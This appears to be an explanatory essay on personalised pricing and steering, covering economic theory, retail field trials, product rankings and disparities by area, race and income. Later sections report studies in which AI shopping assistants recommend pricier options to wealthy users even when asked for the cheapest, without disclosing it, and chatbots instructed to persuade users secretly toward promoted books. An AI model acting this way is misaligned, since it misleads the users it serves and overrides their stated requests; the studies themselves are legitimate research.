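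The right grouping can benefit the ten lamp customers as a whole. For example, the shop could put the $20 customer in a group with one $40 customer, both $30 customers in a second group with those who would pay $50, $70 and $90, and the other $40 customer in a third with those who would pay $60 and $80. If the shop picks the lower price whenever two are equally profitable, it charges the three groups $20, $30 and $40 respectively. Everyone buys, profit is $310 and consumer surplus is $200. Both figures are higher than with a single price.

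A shop that could choose its own groups would prefer the postcode groups, which bring in $360. The theorem shows only what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect a seller to choose groups that suit its customers. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company that wanted to help consumers could release its data to sellers in a suitable form. But the company would have to put people with the same willingness to pay into different groups at random, just as one of the customers above who would pay $40 is charged $20 and the other is charged $40. People would therefore still have a reason to hide what they would pay.

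Kuwahara's *A Note on ‘The Limits of Price Discrimination’* (2026) gives counterexamples to a secondary claim in the 2015 paper. The claim was that groups with one fixed price each can always replace groups in which the seller chooses prices partly at random. The main result, on the range of possible outcomes, still holds because its proof allowed for random prices.

### When rivals personalise too

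A seller with competitors may not be able to charge people as much as they are willing to pay. Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, studied two sellers in different places. Suppose two lamp shops stand at opposite ends of a mile-long street, with customers spread evenly along it. A lamp costs each shop $20, and customers would pay $10 to avoid walking a mile. If each shop has to charge everyone the same price, both charge $30. A shop that lowered its price would win some customers from the middle of the street, but it would earn less from people who live nearby and would have come anyway.

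If the shops know where everyone lives, they compete for each person separately. For somebody a quarter of a mile from the left-hand shop, going to the right-hand one costs an extra $5 in walking, so the left-hand shop can make the sale at $25 even if the right-hand shop cuts its price to $20. Somebody next door to a shop pays $30, and somebody in the middle pays $20. Nobody pays more than before, and the average markup falls from $10 to $5. The walk can stand for any reason to prefer one seller, such as liking its brand.

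In Thisse and Vives's model, both shops would earn more if neither used customer data to set prices. But a shop that stuck to one price would lose customers to a rival that could undercut it person by person, so both end up discriminating.

Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, found that the effect of personalised prices on profits and consumers depends on how many people buy. If everyone would buy from some firm even without personalised prices, under fairly standard assumptions personalisation lowers profits and raises total consumer surplus. Some people with a strong preference for one seller usually pay more, but they lose less than the others gain.

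The effect can reverse when many people would buy from neither shop. Suppose a customer values the left-hand shop's lamp at $28 and the right-hand shop's at $18. The right-hand shop would have to sell below its $20 cost to win this customer, so the left-hand shop has no competition and charges $28. If the left-hand shop charged everyone $25, the customer would pay $3 less.

How many non-buyers it takes for personalised prices to raise profits or harm consumers depends on how tastes vary. Rhodes and Zhou simulated two firms with three common distributions of tastes. Personalised prices began to raise profits once 11 to 18 percent of people, depending on the distribution, would have bought nothing if each firm charged everyone the same price. They began to lower consumer surplus once that share reached 18 to 29 percent. With a fourth distribution, the exponential, personalised prices harm consumers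 as soon as anyone would buy nothing, however many firms there are. More competitors usually help consumers, because more people then find something they want to buy. In one simulation, personalised prices harmed consumers with six or fewer firms and helped them with more.

Competition also changes who pays more. A lone seller would charge the most to whoever values the product most, but competing sellers charge the highest markups to people who see the biggest gap in value between their favourite option and the next best one. Rhodes and Zhou point out that rich customers who would pay a lot for either firm's product may therefore get low prices, because that gap is small for them.

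Consumers may do worst when only some firms have the data to personalise prices. If nearly everybody buys, a firm with data can use low targeted prices to win customers whom a rival's product would have suited better. Rhodes and Zhou mention Amazon, which knows much more about shoppers than the small retailers on its site do. In such a market, consumers could gain from a rule that made the better-informed firm share its data or stopped it from personalising prices.

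*Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026), an article from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, cites Rhodes and Zhou to argue that competition in personalised prices can help grocery shoppers, since nearly everyone buys groceries. It doesn't mention that the result reverses when many people don't buy the product. Far fewer people buy smoked salmon than buy groceries in general, so the favourable result may hold for some products in a shop and not for others.

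The article also reports that over 60 percent of the customers in Dubé and Misra's study would have paid less than the best single price, but it omits that total consumer surplus fell. CCIA has better support for its argument that pricing algorithms can't tell exactly how much each customer would pay. Even with every customer feature, ZipRecruiter's expected profit was only 30 percent of what first-degree discrimination would have earned.

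Mistakes by pricing algorithms can protect consumers less when competing firms make the same ones. Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, model two firms that each use an algorithm to decide who gets a discount. Suppose each algorithm classifies 80 percent of customers correctly. A customer who would pay full price has a 36 percent chance of mistakenly getting a discount from at least one firm if the errors are independent, but only a 20 percent chance if both firms use the same algorithm. For a customer who would buy only at a discount, sharing an algorithm raises the chance that neither firm offers one from 4 to 20 percent.

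Jo and colleagues prove that consumers do worse the more the errors of the two firms' algorithms coincide, as long as both firms find it worthwhile to follow their algorithms. They also find that a firm will sometimes choose a less accurate algorithm because its errors match a rival's more closely. Firms' errors could coincide without any agreement, for example because the firms buy the same data or software.

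### Personalised coupons at a large retailer

Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, provide recent field evidence from retail. They worked with a large American online seller of home decor that emails its customers a daily coupon for 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20 percent off. Their system uses each customer's history to predict the probability q of a purchase at each discount v. In its basic form, it sends the discount with the highest value of

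(1 − v) × q.

Suppose a customer has a 5 percent chance of buying with 10 percent off and a 5.2 percent chance with 20 percent off. The small coupon scores 4.5 and the large one about 4.2, so this customer gets 10 percent off. If the larger coupon raises another customer's chance from 2 to 3 percent, the scores are 1.8 and 2.4, and that customer gets 20 percent off. Staff can adjust the formula each day to make the coupons more or less generous overall.

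In May and June 2024, the retailer tried the system on a random half of more than 20 million customers. Revenue per customer was 4.5 percent higher in that half than in the other, and the retailer adopted the system for everyone. The system sent fewer mid-sized coupons than the old method, giving large discounts to people who needed persuading and small ones to people who were going to buy anyway. The old method also gave different discounts to different clusters of customers, so the trial did not compare the system with a single discount for everyone, and it did not measure consumer surplus.

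The system also tended to send smaller discounts to people who had recently received good coupons, because they responded less to another one. Otherwise, the best coupons tended to go to customers who opened the most emails, because the system treated them as bargain hunters in its predictions. A customer who bought just as much but ignored the emails would probably have received a smaller discount.

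## Showing people different products at the same prices

Suppose Birch, the shop that steers visitors towards different kettles without changing any prices, gets new stock. It now earns $4 on a cheap kettle and $15 on an expensive one, and it has room for only one of them at the top of each visitor's page. Birch's system predicts that Ruth and Daniel would each buy the cheap kettle with probability 0.30 if they saw it there. For the expensive kettle, it predicts a probability of 0.06 for Ruth and 0.10 for Daniel.

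Birch ranks the two kettles by expected margin.

| Shopper | Cheap kettle | Dear kettle | Kettle on the page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 0.30 × $4 = $1.20 | 0.06 × $15 = $0.90 | Cheap |
| Daniel | 0.30 × $4 = $1.20 | 0.10 × $15 = $1.50 | Dear |

Daniel sees the expensive kettle although he is three times as likely to buy the cheap one, which therefore probably suits him better. The page switches to the expensive kettle once the predicted chance of buying it passes 8 percent, because 0.08 × $15 is $1.20. Shoppers at 7.9 and 8.1 percent are almost identical but see different pages. A personalised price might differ by a few cents between them, but the top of the page has to show one kettle or the other.

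Of 100 shoppers like Daniel, 30 would buy the cheap kettle and 10 would buy the expensive one. Birch sells 20 fewer kettles by showing them the expensive one, but earns $150 instead of $120. If the cheap kettle leaves each of its buyers $6 of surplus, those 100 shoppers lose $180 by not seeing it. The ten who buy the expensive kettle would need an average surplus of $18 to make up for that. If they get $10 each, the shoppers lose $80 overall and Birch gains $30.

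This assumes that nobody scrolls. If everyone who dislikes the first kettle finds the other one further down, most of the loss disappears.

The prediction of 0.10 also doesn't show why Daniel is more likely than Ruth to buy the expensive kettle. He may drink green tea, which needs cooler water, or he may have money to spare. The European Union's note to the OECD (2018) on personalised pricing distinguishes rankings that fit a person's tastes from rankings that fit their maximum willingness to pay, and says the second kind has an element of personalised pricing. It treats hiding the cheaper products altogether as even closer to a personalised price. If Birch hid the cheap kettle from Daniel, the lowest price he could pay there for a kettle would rise, much as if Birch had raised a price for him alone.

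### What researchers found on shopping sites

In June 2012, The Wall Street Journal's *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels* made steering widely known. Orbitz had noticed that Mac users spent more on hotels than Windows users (as much as 30 percent more, according to CBS News' *Orbitz Steers Mac Users To Pricier Hotels*) and had made this one of the many factors in its ranking. Mac and PC users saw the same hotels in Las Vegas, Orlando, Philadelphia and Boston. But in Miami Beach, the first page showed Mac users pricier boutique hotels and PC users different, cheaper ones, according to Verdict's *The Orbitz Controversy* (2012).

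Orbitz replied that customers could sort by price if they wished. Its chief executive, Barney Harford, also said that 90 percent of customers booked a hotel from the first page, which listed about 25. Half booked one of the top five, and a quarter booked the first. These figures suggest that many customers never scroll far, though they overstate the effect of position because Orbitz was trying to put the hotels people wanted at the top.

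Orbitz dropped the Mac rule after a month. For *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak, Soeller and colleagues then looked for similar practices at 16 American shops and travel sites. They ran the same searches from the browsers of 300 real people and from fake accounts that differed in one respect at a time. They also used duplicate accounts to measure how much pages varied even when the accounts were identical.

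In the searches by real users, Sears was the only site where the order of products was related to price, and it put cheaper products nearer the top for those users than in the control searches. Tests with fake accounts found steering towards expensive products at three sites. Expedia and Hotels.com used browser cookies to sort visitors into three groups at random, and two of the groups at Expedia saw more expensive hotels at the top than the third did. Clearing the cookies put a visitor into a new random group. Like Amazon's price test in 2000, this treated people differently without using any information about them, so a shopper who sees expensive hotels can't conclude that the site has judged them to be rich.

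Home Depot showed phone users a more expensive and almost entirely different set of products than it showed desktop users. Hannak and colleagues could not tell whether this steering was deliberate. It may have been a side effect of running separate versions of the site for phones and computers.

Most of the tests found no steering. At Priceline, for example, a person's past clicks or bookings changed the order of the hotel results, but the new order was unrelated to price. These null results cover only the features the researchers varied, and the sites may have changed their systems since 2014.

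The European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018) compared personalised ranking with personalised pricing. Its mystery shoppers visited 160 websites in eight EU countries and found personalised ranking on 61 percent of them, including 92 percent of those selling airline tickets, 76 percent of those selling hotel rooms, 41 percent of those selling sports shoes and 36 percent of those selling televisions. For identical products, personalisation was associated with a different price in only 6 percent of cases, and the median difference was under 1.6 percent. The personalised prices were not consistently higher or lower.

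So in 2018, as far as the shoppers could see, these sites widely personalised their pages but rarely their prices. The Commission warns that its method could have missed personalised prices, because sellers' techniques were advanced and changing fast. The 61 percent figure also includes every kind of reordering, such as a different order for visitors who arrived from a price-comparison site. It doesn't show how many people saw more expensive products as a result.

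### Whether personalised rankings help shoppers

A personalised ranking can save people from searching through things they don't want. The best field evidence comes from a randomised experiment at a large online retailer, analysed in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024). Some customers saw products in an order chosen for them, and others saw a standard order based on bestsellers. The personalised order led people to look at more products and to buy more.

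A shop can sell more by promoting products that don't suit its customers, so more purchases don't prove that shoppers gained. Donnelly and colleagues therefore estimated a model of how people search and what they value, and used it to work out what the ranking algorithm was optimising for. The algorithm put some weight on profit, but personalised rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially compared with the bestseller order. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a retailer may have good reason to serve its customers well, because it wants them to come back.

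The result depends on the model as well as the experiment, and it describes one retailer. It is also a total across customers, so it can hide losses for some of them.

*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) estimates the trade-offs between ranking products for revenue, for number of sales and for consumer welfare, and finds that they are limited. Their size depends largely on which products benefit most from a high position. Moving those products up raises sales, but it helps consumers only if people also value those products highly for their price. In the kettle example, the aims conflict because Birch earns almost four times as much on the expensive kettle as on the cheap one. If it earned the same on both, a ranking by expected margin would show both shoppers the cheap one.

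Sellers may also change their prices in response to the ranking. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* finds that ranking products by how much each consumer would like them may lead pricing algorithms to charge more. Cutting a product's price normally also moves it up the page. A price cut does less to improve a product's position when each person's favourites come first, so sellers have less reason to make one. Everyone who buys the product then pays more, including people whose ranking perfectly matches their tastes.

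*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) reaches a related result for an AI assistant that shortlists products. In its model, consumer surplus rises in every equilibrium with one assortment of products but falls in some equilibria with another. In the second case, the assistant keeps the best product on the list and ranks it correctly, but comparing the listed products leads consumers to a worse purchase. Some consumers who buy the same product as before also pay more for it. These results are theoretical, and it is unknown how often real markets resemble the second case.

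### AI assistants that know who is rich

An AI assistant that shops for its user has no obvious reason to rank products by the shop's profit margin. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether such assistants would steer people anyway. In about 325,000 trials, 13 language models recommended flights, health insurance plans and computer science PhD programmes to invented users.

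Each of the three catalogues had 200 options at fixed prices. The flights, all between Denver and Chicago, cost from $91 to $883, and the insurance plans cost from $85 to $1,350 a month. The 32 users, all called Alex, covered every combination of five attributes with two levels each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Half were wealthy and half were short of money, with the other four attributes balanced between the two groups.

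All the users made the same requests, such as "Find me a flight". The assistant had to search the catalogue and return five recommendations. In the main version of the test, it could also look up the user's attributes one by one, but it didn't have to. Most of the models looked up the user's finances in nearly every trial.

Priyanshu and colleagues measured a group gap, the difference between two groups in an average outcome. In their study, the gap was the average price of products recommended to wealthy users minus the average for poor users.

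| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | omitted |
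| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | omitted | omitted |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | omitted | omitted |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

The omitted results come from models that invented products or prices too often. Every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5-2B, recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in each remaining category. The pattern was statistically significant in all of these categories for eight of the 13 models.

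The two models with the smallest flight gaps seem to have them for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30 percent of trials. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87 percent but made little use of the information when choosing flights, so a model can have data showing that a user is rich without acting on it. Among the larger models, the gap does not follow a simple trend with capability. GPT-5.5 has a smaller gap than GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.8 has the largest of all.

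Most of the gap came from recommending expensive options to wealthy users. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, the average recommended fare was $85 higher for wealthy users and $51 lower for poor ones. For insurance, the average was $172 higher for wealthy users and $14 lower for poor ones, though the $14 decrease is too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was different for PhD programmes, where poor users moved further down the price range than wealthy ones did.

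A user might not escape the pattern by changing assistants, because the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models mostly recommended the most expensive options to the same wealthy users. Such similarities among shopping assistants could hurt consumers much as shared errors do in Jo and colleagues' model of discounts.

### Hiding parts of the profile

In another version of the test, the assistant had no user profile and could only read the user's inbox. The inbox held ten emails, two about each attribute. Emails for rich and poor users had the same subject lines but different contents. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, a wealthy user's email included capital gains of $847,000 and a poor user's included wages of $31,400. The table gives the flight gap for four of the models.

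| What the assistant could read | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full profile | $107 | $92 | $198 | $177 |
| Profile without employment | $117 | $123 | $224 | $197 |
| Profile without finances | −$11 | −$1 | $4 | $17 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $41 | $59 | $91 |
| Any two emails | $68 | $149 | $248 | $175 |
| Subject lines only | $1 | $0 | −$2 | −$1 |

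With the whole inbox, the average gap was about a third of what it was with the profile. Letting the assistant open only two emails made the gap much larger for these four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails in 97 percent of these trials, so it chose a flight with little information about the user except how much money they had. A privacy setting that limits how much an assistant reads could therefore widen the gap if the assistant picks what to read.

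Hiding an attribute other than finances usually left the gap in place and sometimes widened it. Hiding a user's employment raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40 percent, from $122 to $171 a month. The gap rose from $217 to $246 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models gave more weight to the remaining financial information.

Hiding the invented users' finances removed almost the whole gap, but doing the same for real people might remove less of it. The invented users covered every combination of attributes, so those with executive jobs or homes in expensive neighbourhoods were no more likely than the others to count as wealthy. Once the finances were hidden, nothing in the profile could distinguish wealthy users from the rest, so the gap had to be close to zero. Real people's jobs and addresses are related to their wealth,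 and an assistant could use them to infer much of what a privacy setting had hidden.

### Preference, ability to pay and the word "cheapest"

A price gap doesn't by itself show that anybody got bad advice. Wealthy users mostly got direct flights, better cabins and insurance with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before cover starts), and they may well have wanted those things. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that when users have expressed no preference about price, it is unclear whether the gap leaves them better or worse off.

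A good assistant needs to know how much more a person values one option than another. Suppose a direct flight costs $250 and a flight with one stop costs $130. Two equally wealthy travellers are willing to pay the following amounts.

| Traveller | Direct flight | One stop | Surplus from direct | Surplus from one stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hates changing planes | $400 | $240 | $150 | $110 |
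| Barely minds | $260 | $240 | $10 | $110 |

Both travellers would pay more than $250 for the direct flight if it were the only one. The first values it at $160 more than the other flight, which justifies the extra $120. The second values it at only $20 more and loses $100 of surplus by taking it. An assistant that recommends the direct flight to both because both can afford it ignores the second traveller's preference, although the recommendation suits the first.

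A traveller's wealth is some evidence of what they prefer, because an extra $120 matters less to someone with plenty of money. An assistant that knew nothing else might reasonably guess that a rich traveller would prefer the direct flight. So when people ask for a flight without stating a preference, good service and upselling can produce the same gap between what rich and poor travellers are shown.

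A user who says "find the cheapest" is asking for flights to be ranked by price, so the user's wealth should not affect the ranking. In trials with this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Each answer contained five flights and only one could be the cheapest, so an average of $128 may be quite close to what the users asked for. But listing five flights can't explain why the average for wealthy users was more than twice as high.

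The models rank differently on this test than on the overall gap. Claude Opus 4.8 has the largest gap when all the requests are averaged, but it mostly followed the request when users asked for the cheapest flight. Much of its overall gap could therefore reflect guesses about what users wanted. Such guesses can't explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on this test, because it gave wealthy users more expensive flights even though they had asked for the cheapest.

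When users asked for the cheapest flight, the models usually presented a more expensive one without saying that a cheaper one existed or that the user's wealth had affected the choice. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models read "cheapest" as the cheapest among the flights this person would be comfortable paying for. That may be the right reading for some users, since few people want two stops and a departure before dawn. But an assistant could still put the cheapest flight first and mention a better one, which the models seldom did.

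Giving a price limit narrowed the gap more than describing the preference in words. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly vanished for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that improvement is arithmetic, because flights between $91 and $200 can't differ by more than $109. Still, setting a limit may be a practical remedy for people who know roughly what they want to spend.

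Poor users can also fail to get what they ask for. When users asked for the most comfortable flight, the models recommended more expensive flights to everyone, but wealthy users' flights still cost more than poor users'. "Most comfortable" leaves more room for judgement than "cheapest", so this is weaker evidence that the models ignored the instruction. If they did, they harmed poor users, who asked for comfort and got something cheaper. If a model did the same with health insurance, it could steer a poor person with a chronic illness to a plan that covers too little, and a measure based only on prices would count this as a saving.

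The experiment has other limits, most of which Priyanshu and colleagues list. It involved no real users, included only American options, and did not measure whether anyone would have been happier with a different recommendation. The invented users were either clearly rich or clearly poor, which may give a stronger signal than real incomes do. Each trial was a single exchange with a neutral system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), so the results may differ for assistants that have long memories or are instructed to ignore wealth.

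OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all their models in the study. OpenAI now has GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic has Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Google has Gemini 4. The gaps among the older models did not shrink steadily from one generation to the next, so the new models may have gaps too.

### When a seller influences the assistant

The assistants in that experiment searched a neutral catalogue, but in a real shop someone usually has an interest in what an assistant recommends. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose an e-book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random and promoted them in one of five ways. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five language models, including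 GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| How the books were promoted | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

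The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually promoted, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no promotion. About 20 percent of people would have chosen a promoted book by chance, and a high position alone made little difference. This gives some reason to doubt that Orbitz's customers booked the first hotel only because it was listed first. What the chatbot said about a book mattered far more than the book's position, and warnings and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

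It is harder to say whether the persuaded readers were worse off. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of their book, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the five methods. After learning which books had been promoted, about 5 percentage points fewer people in the persuasion groups kept theirs. A single one-dollar offer is a coarse measure of surplus, and a free book matters less than a flight or an insurance plan.

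A marketplace can also steer an assistant that is trying to serve its user. In *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), AI agents shopped on nine simulated sites for products that met stated requirements, such as the cheapest laptop with certain features. Each task had one best product, which the agents bought 78.6 percent of the time on neutral sites. When the sites used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored positions, late charges and claims of scarcity, the figure fell to 17.3 percent, although the products and prices were the same.

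Position mattered much more to these agents than it did to Salvi and colleagues' readers. In one test, moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60. The agents had already looked at it 45 times out of 60 in its old position, so the slot changed how they judged the product as well as whether they saw it. In a test with 2,112 products across 88 pages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best one in 90 percent of trials on a neutral site. On the site with sales techniques, it failed to buy the best one in all 50 attempts because it always stopped on the first page.

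Newer models did better in the smaller shops. On a general shopping site that used these techniques, GPT-5.5 made the best purchase in 11.7 percent of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7 percent when both had little time to reason. More time raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 90 percent. Li and colleagues also built a procedure that makes an agent write down the user's aim before it starts and check its choice before it pays. In the large shop, this procedure raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from zero to 80 percent. If better protection depends on a newer model or more computing time, people with cheaper assistants may end up with worse purchases, though Li and colleagues did not study who uses which assistants.

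Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure this kind of influence in money. They offered language models two matched products, added one sentence to the description of the first, and then raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. If models choose a product labeled "Recommended by audio experts" half the time at a price 10 percent above its rival's, the sentence is worth 10 percent. Six of the wordings they tried each won at least 95 percent of choices when the prices were equal, but their values ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent of the price. Some of that value may be reasonable, since a claim that thousands of customers chose a product is informative if true. But the seller writes the sentence, and a buyer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell how much more they are paying because of it.

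### Race and gender

There is much less evidence that AI shopping advice differs by race or gender. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to suggest ten products for each of 15 groups defined by race and gender. Distinctive words included "hair", "oil" and "beard" in the suggestions for Black people, "facial", "tea" and "rice" in those for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" in those for white people.

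Xu and colleagues named the group in their prompt and asked why its members would need each product, which was likely to elicit stereotypes. A shopping system would seldom receive such a request and would more often have a name, an address or a purchase history. The study analysed only 225 responses, and its text and table contradict each other on whether men or women had distinctive words. It also counted words, not prices, so the differences in recommended products can't show which group would have paid more or been less satisfied with its purchases.

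## How group differences arise when nobody intends them

When people say that a seller created a price gap between groups without intent, they can mean four things. The seller may not have used group membership to set its prices. It may not have wanted one group to pay more. It may not have foreseen that this would happen. Or it may have foreseen the gap and gone ahead because it wanted the profit and was indifferent to the gap.

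Suppose most people in the lamp shop's group A belong to an ethnic minority. The shop sets prices by postcode alone, charging group A $60 and group B $30. If the owner chose postcodes because she wanted the minority to pay more, she wanted the gap even though she never used anyone's ethnicity. If she only compared profits and never asked who lived where, she neither wanted the gap nor foresaw it. If a customer then shows her the census figures and she keeps the same prices, she now foresees the gap, though she may still not want it. Someone can also use a trait such as sex to prevent a gap, as when an employer advertises a job separately to men and women so that equal numbers of each see it.

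A seller who personalises prices deliberately charges more to people who will pay more, even if the resulting difference between groups is unintended. If a learned system sets the prices or picks the products, questions about intent apply to the people who chose its training data and its target.

The best-documented cases use data from 2012 to 2019. They show how gaps can arise, but the companies may have changed their systems since.

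### Staples and the nearest rival

In 2012 the office-supplies chain Staples offered the same stapler online for $15.79 to one shopper and $14.29 to another a few miles away. According to TheBlaze's *Think You're Getting a Good Deal* (2012), the Wall Street Journal tested about 42,000 ZIP codes (US postcodes) and found that Staples' website estimated where visitors were and usually gave a discount to people within 20 miles of a rival's store.

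The Journal also checked whether prices followed population, local income, race or distance to a Staples store. Distance to a rival's store had by far the strongest correlation and seemed to explain more than 90 percent of the pricing pattern, according to a passage quoted in mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (2013). A shopper with another store nearby can easily refuse a high price, as with the two lamp shops at opposite ends of a street.

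Staples's rivals don't place their stores at random. The *WSJ* (2012) reports an average income of about $59,900 in areas that mostly saw discounts and $48,700 in areas that mostly saw higher prices. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that people in the American countryside are poorer on average than people in large cities and may have to travel for hours to reach another shop. Staples therefore charged poorer areas more by basing prices on the location of shops, and it didn't need income data to do so.

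The 90 percent figure helps explain why the prices differed, but it doesn't make the income gap any smaller. Distance was also not the whole explanation. The Bronx, Manhattan and Staten Island regularly had higher prices than Brooklyn and Queens, even though the higher-priced boroughs had competitors too.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow's estimates for American chain stores suggest that pricing by local conditions does not always hurt the poor. A rule like Staples' can favour rich or poor areas, depending on where competitors are.

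### The Princeton Review's price map

The Princeton Review, an American company that prepares students for university entrance exams, asked online customers for their ZIP code before showing them a price. Four Harvard students entered 32,989 ZIP codes for *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*. The same 24 hours of online tutoring cost $2,760 in 74 percent of the ZIP codes, $3,000 in 18 percent and $3,240 in 8 percent.

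Journalists at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica then compared census data with the prices of the most expensive package, which ranged from $6,600 to $8,400. Larson, Mattu and Angwin found in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting* that Asian people were 1.8 times as likely as others to live in an area with one of the higher prices. People in areas with a median household income above $73,632 were about twice as likely as people elsewhere to see one of these higher prices.

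Larson and colleagues tested whether income explained the Asian gap by splitting the country at the national median income. Asian people were 1.4 times as likely as others to face a higher price in the richer half, and 2.2 times as likely in the poorer half. ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* gives the example of a ZIP code in Flushing, New York, that had the highest price, although its median household income was $41,884. Its residents were 70.5 percent Asian. Affluent parts of Dallas were among the places with the lowest price.

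The company replied that its higher-priced areas also had more journalists, Democrats and people in finance. This fairly explains how such a gap can arise, because any group that lives mostly in expensive regions will show one. But the results stayed much the same when Larson and colleagues left out New York, so the city was not the only cause.

The company also said that its prices reflected local costs and competition, and that tutors usually lived in the same areas as their students. The Harvard students argued that online tutoring should in theory cost the same everywhere, because it draws on the same tutors. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that the company may have tested prices and kept the higher ones where people still bought. To the extent that the price differences reflect tutors' pay, they are not price discrimination in the economist's sense, but checking this requires the company's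 costs in each region as well as a map of its prices.

The company called the differences in impact "incidental". It knew about them by the time ProPublica published in 2015, so if it kept the same map after that, it did so knowing the map's effects.

### Ride fares in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft to publish data on their trips. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) started with about 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. They dropped shared rides and incomplete records, which left about 68 million trips, and calculated the average fare per mile for each census tract (roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people).

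They then split the tracts at some threshold, such as 20 percent non-white residents, and calculated

d = (average fare below the threshold − average fare above it) / standard deviation of fares.

They repeated this at many thresholds and took a weighted average of the results. A negative d means fares are higher where the group makes up a larger share of residents. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The table gives the results for the neighbourhoods where trips ended.

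| Share of residents who are | Ride-hailing | Taxis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-white | −0.32 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Below the poverty line | −0.28 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Over 40 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Educated to high school level or less | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.41 |

Ride-hailing fares per mile were somewhat higher for trips to poorer and less white neighbourhoods, and considerably higher for trips to those with younger residents. Taxi fares did not vary significantly with a neighbourhood's racial makeup or poverty level.

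These prices are dynamic, and nothing in the data shows that they were also personalised. The fares could differ between neighbourhoods even if the pricing system had no information about a rider's race.

The reason fares differed is less clear. Speed and demand affected fares most, according to GW Today's *Rideshare Users Pay More in Low-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*. Trips to poorer and less white neighbourhoods took longer per mile, and companies charge for time, so slow traffic may explain part of the gap. But these neighbourhoods also had fewer trips, which elsewhere in the city went with lower fares. Pandey and Caliskan suspect a shortage of drivers, who may avoid areas with more crime or follow company bonuses to other parts of the city. They could not test this because the city publishes data on completed trips, but not on ride requests or drivers' locations.

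Comparing fares per mile can also mislead. If a ride costs $2 plus $1 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $2 a mile and an eight-mile trip costs $1.25 a mile. Neighbourhoods where people take short trips would look expensive even if the same rates applied across the city. The taxi figures somewhat weaken this explanation, since taxis also have a starting charge and show no such gap, but people may use taxis for different trips.

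### A careers advert that fewer women saw

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias*, studied advertising rather than consumer prices. A Facebook advert for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics ran in 191 countries, with instructions to show it to men and women over 18. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 25 to 44.

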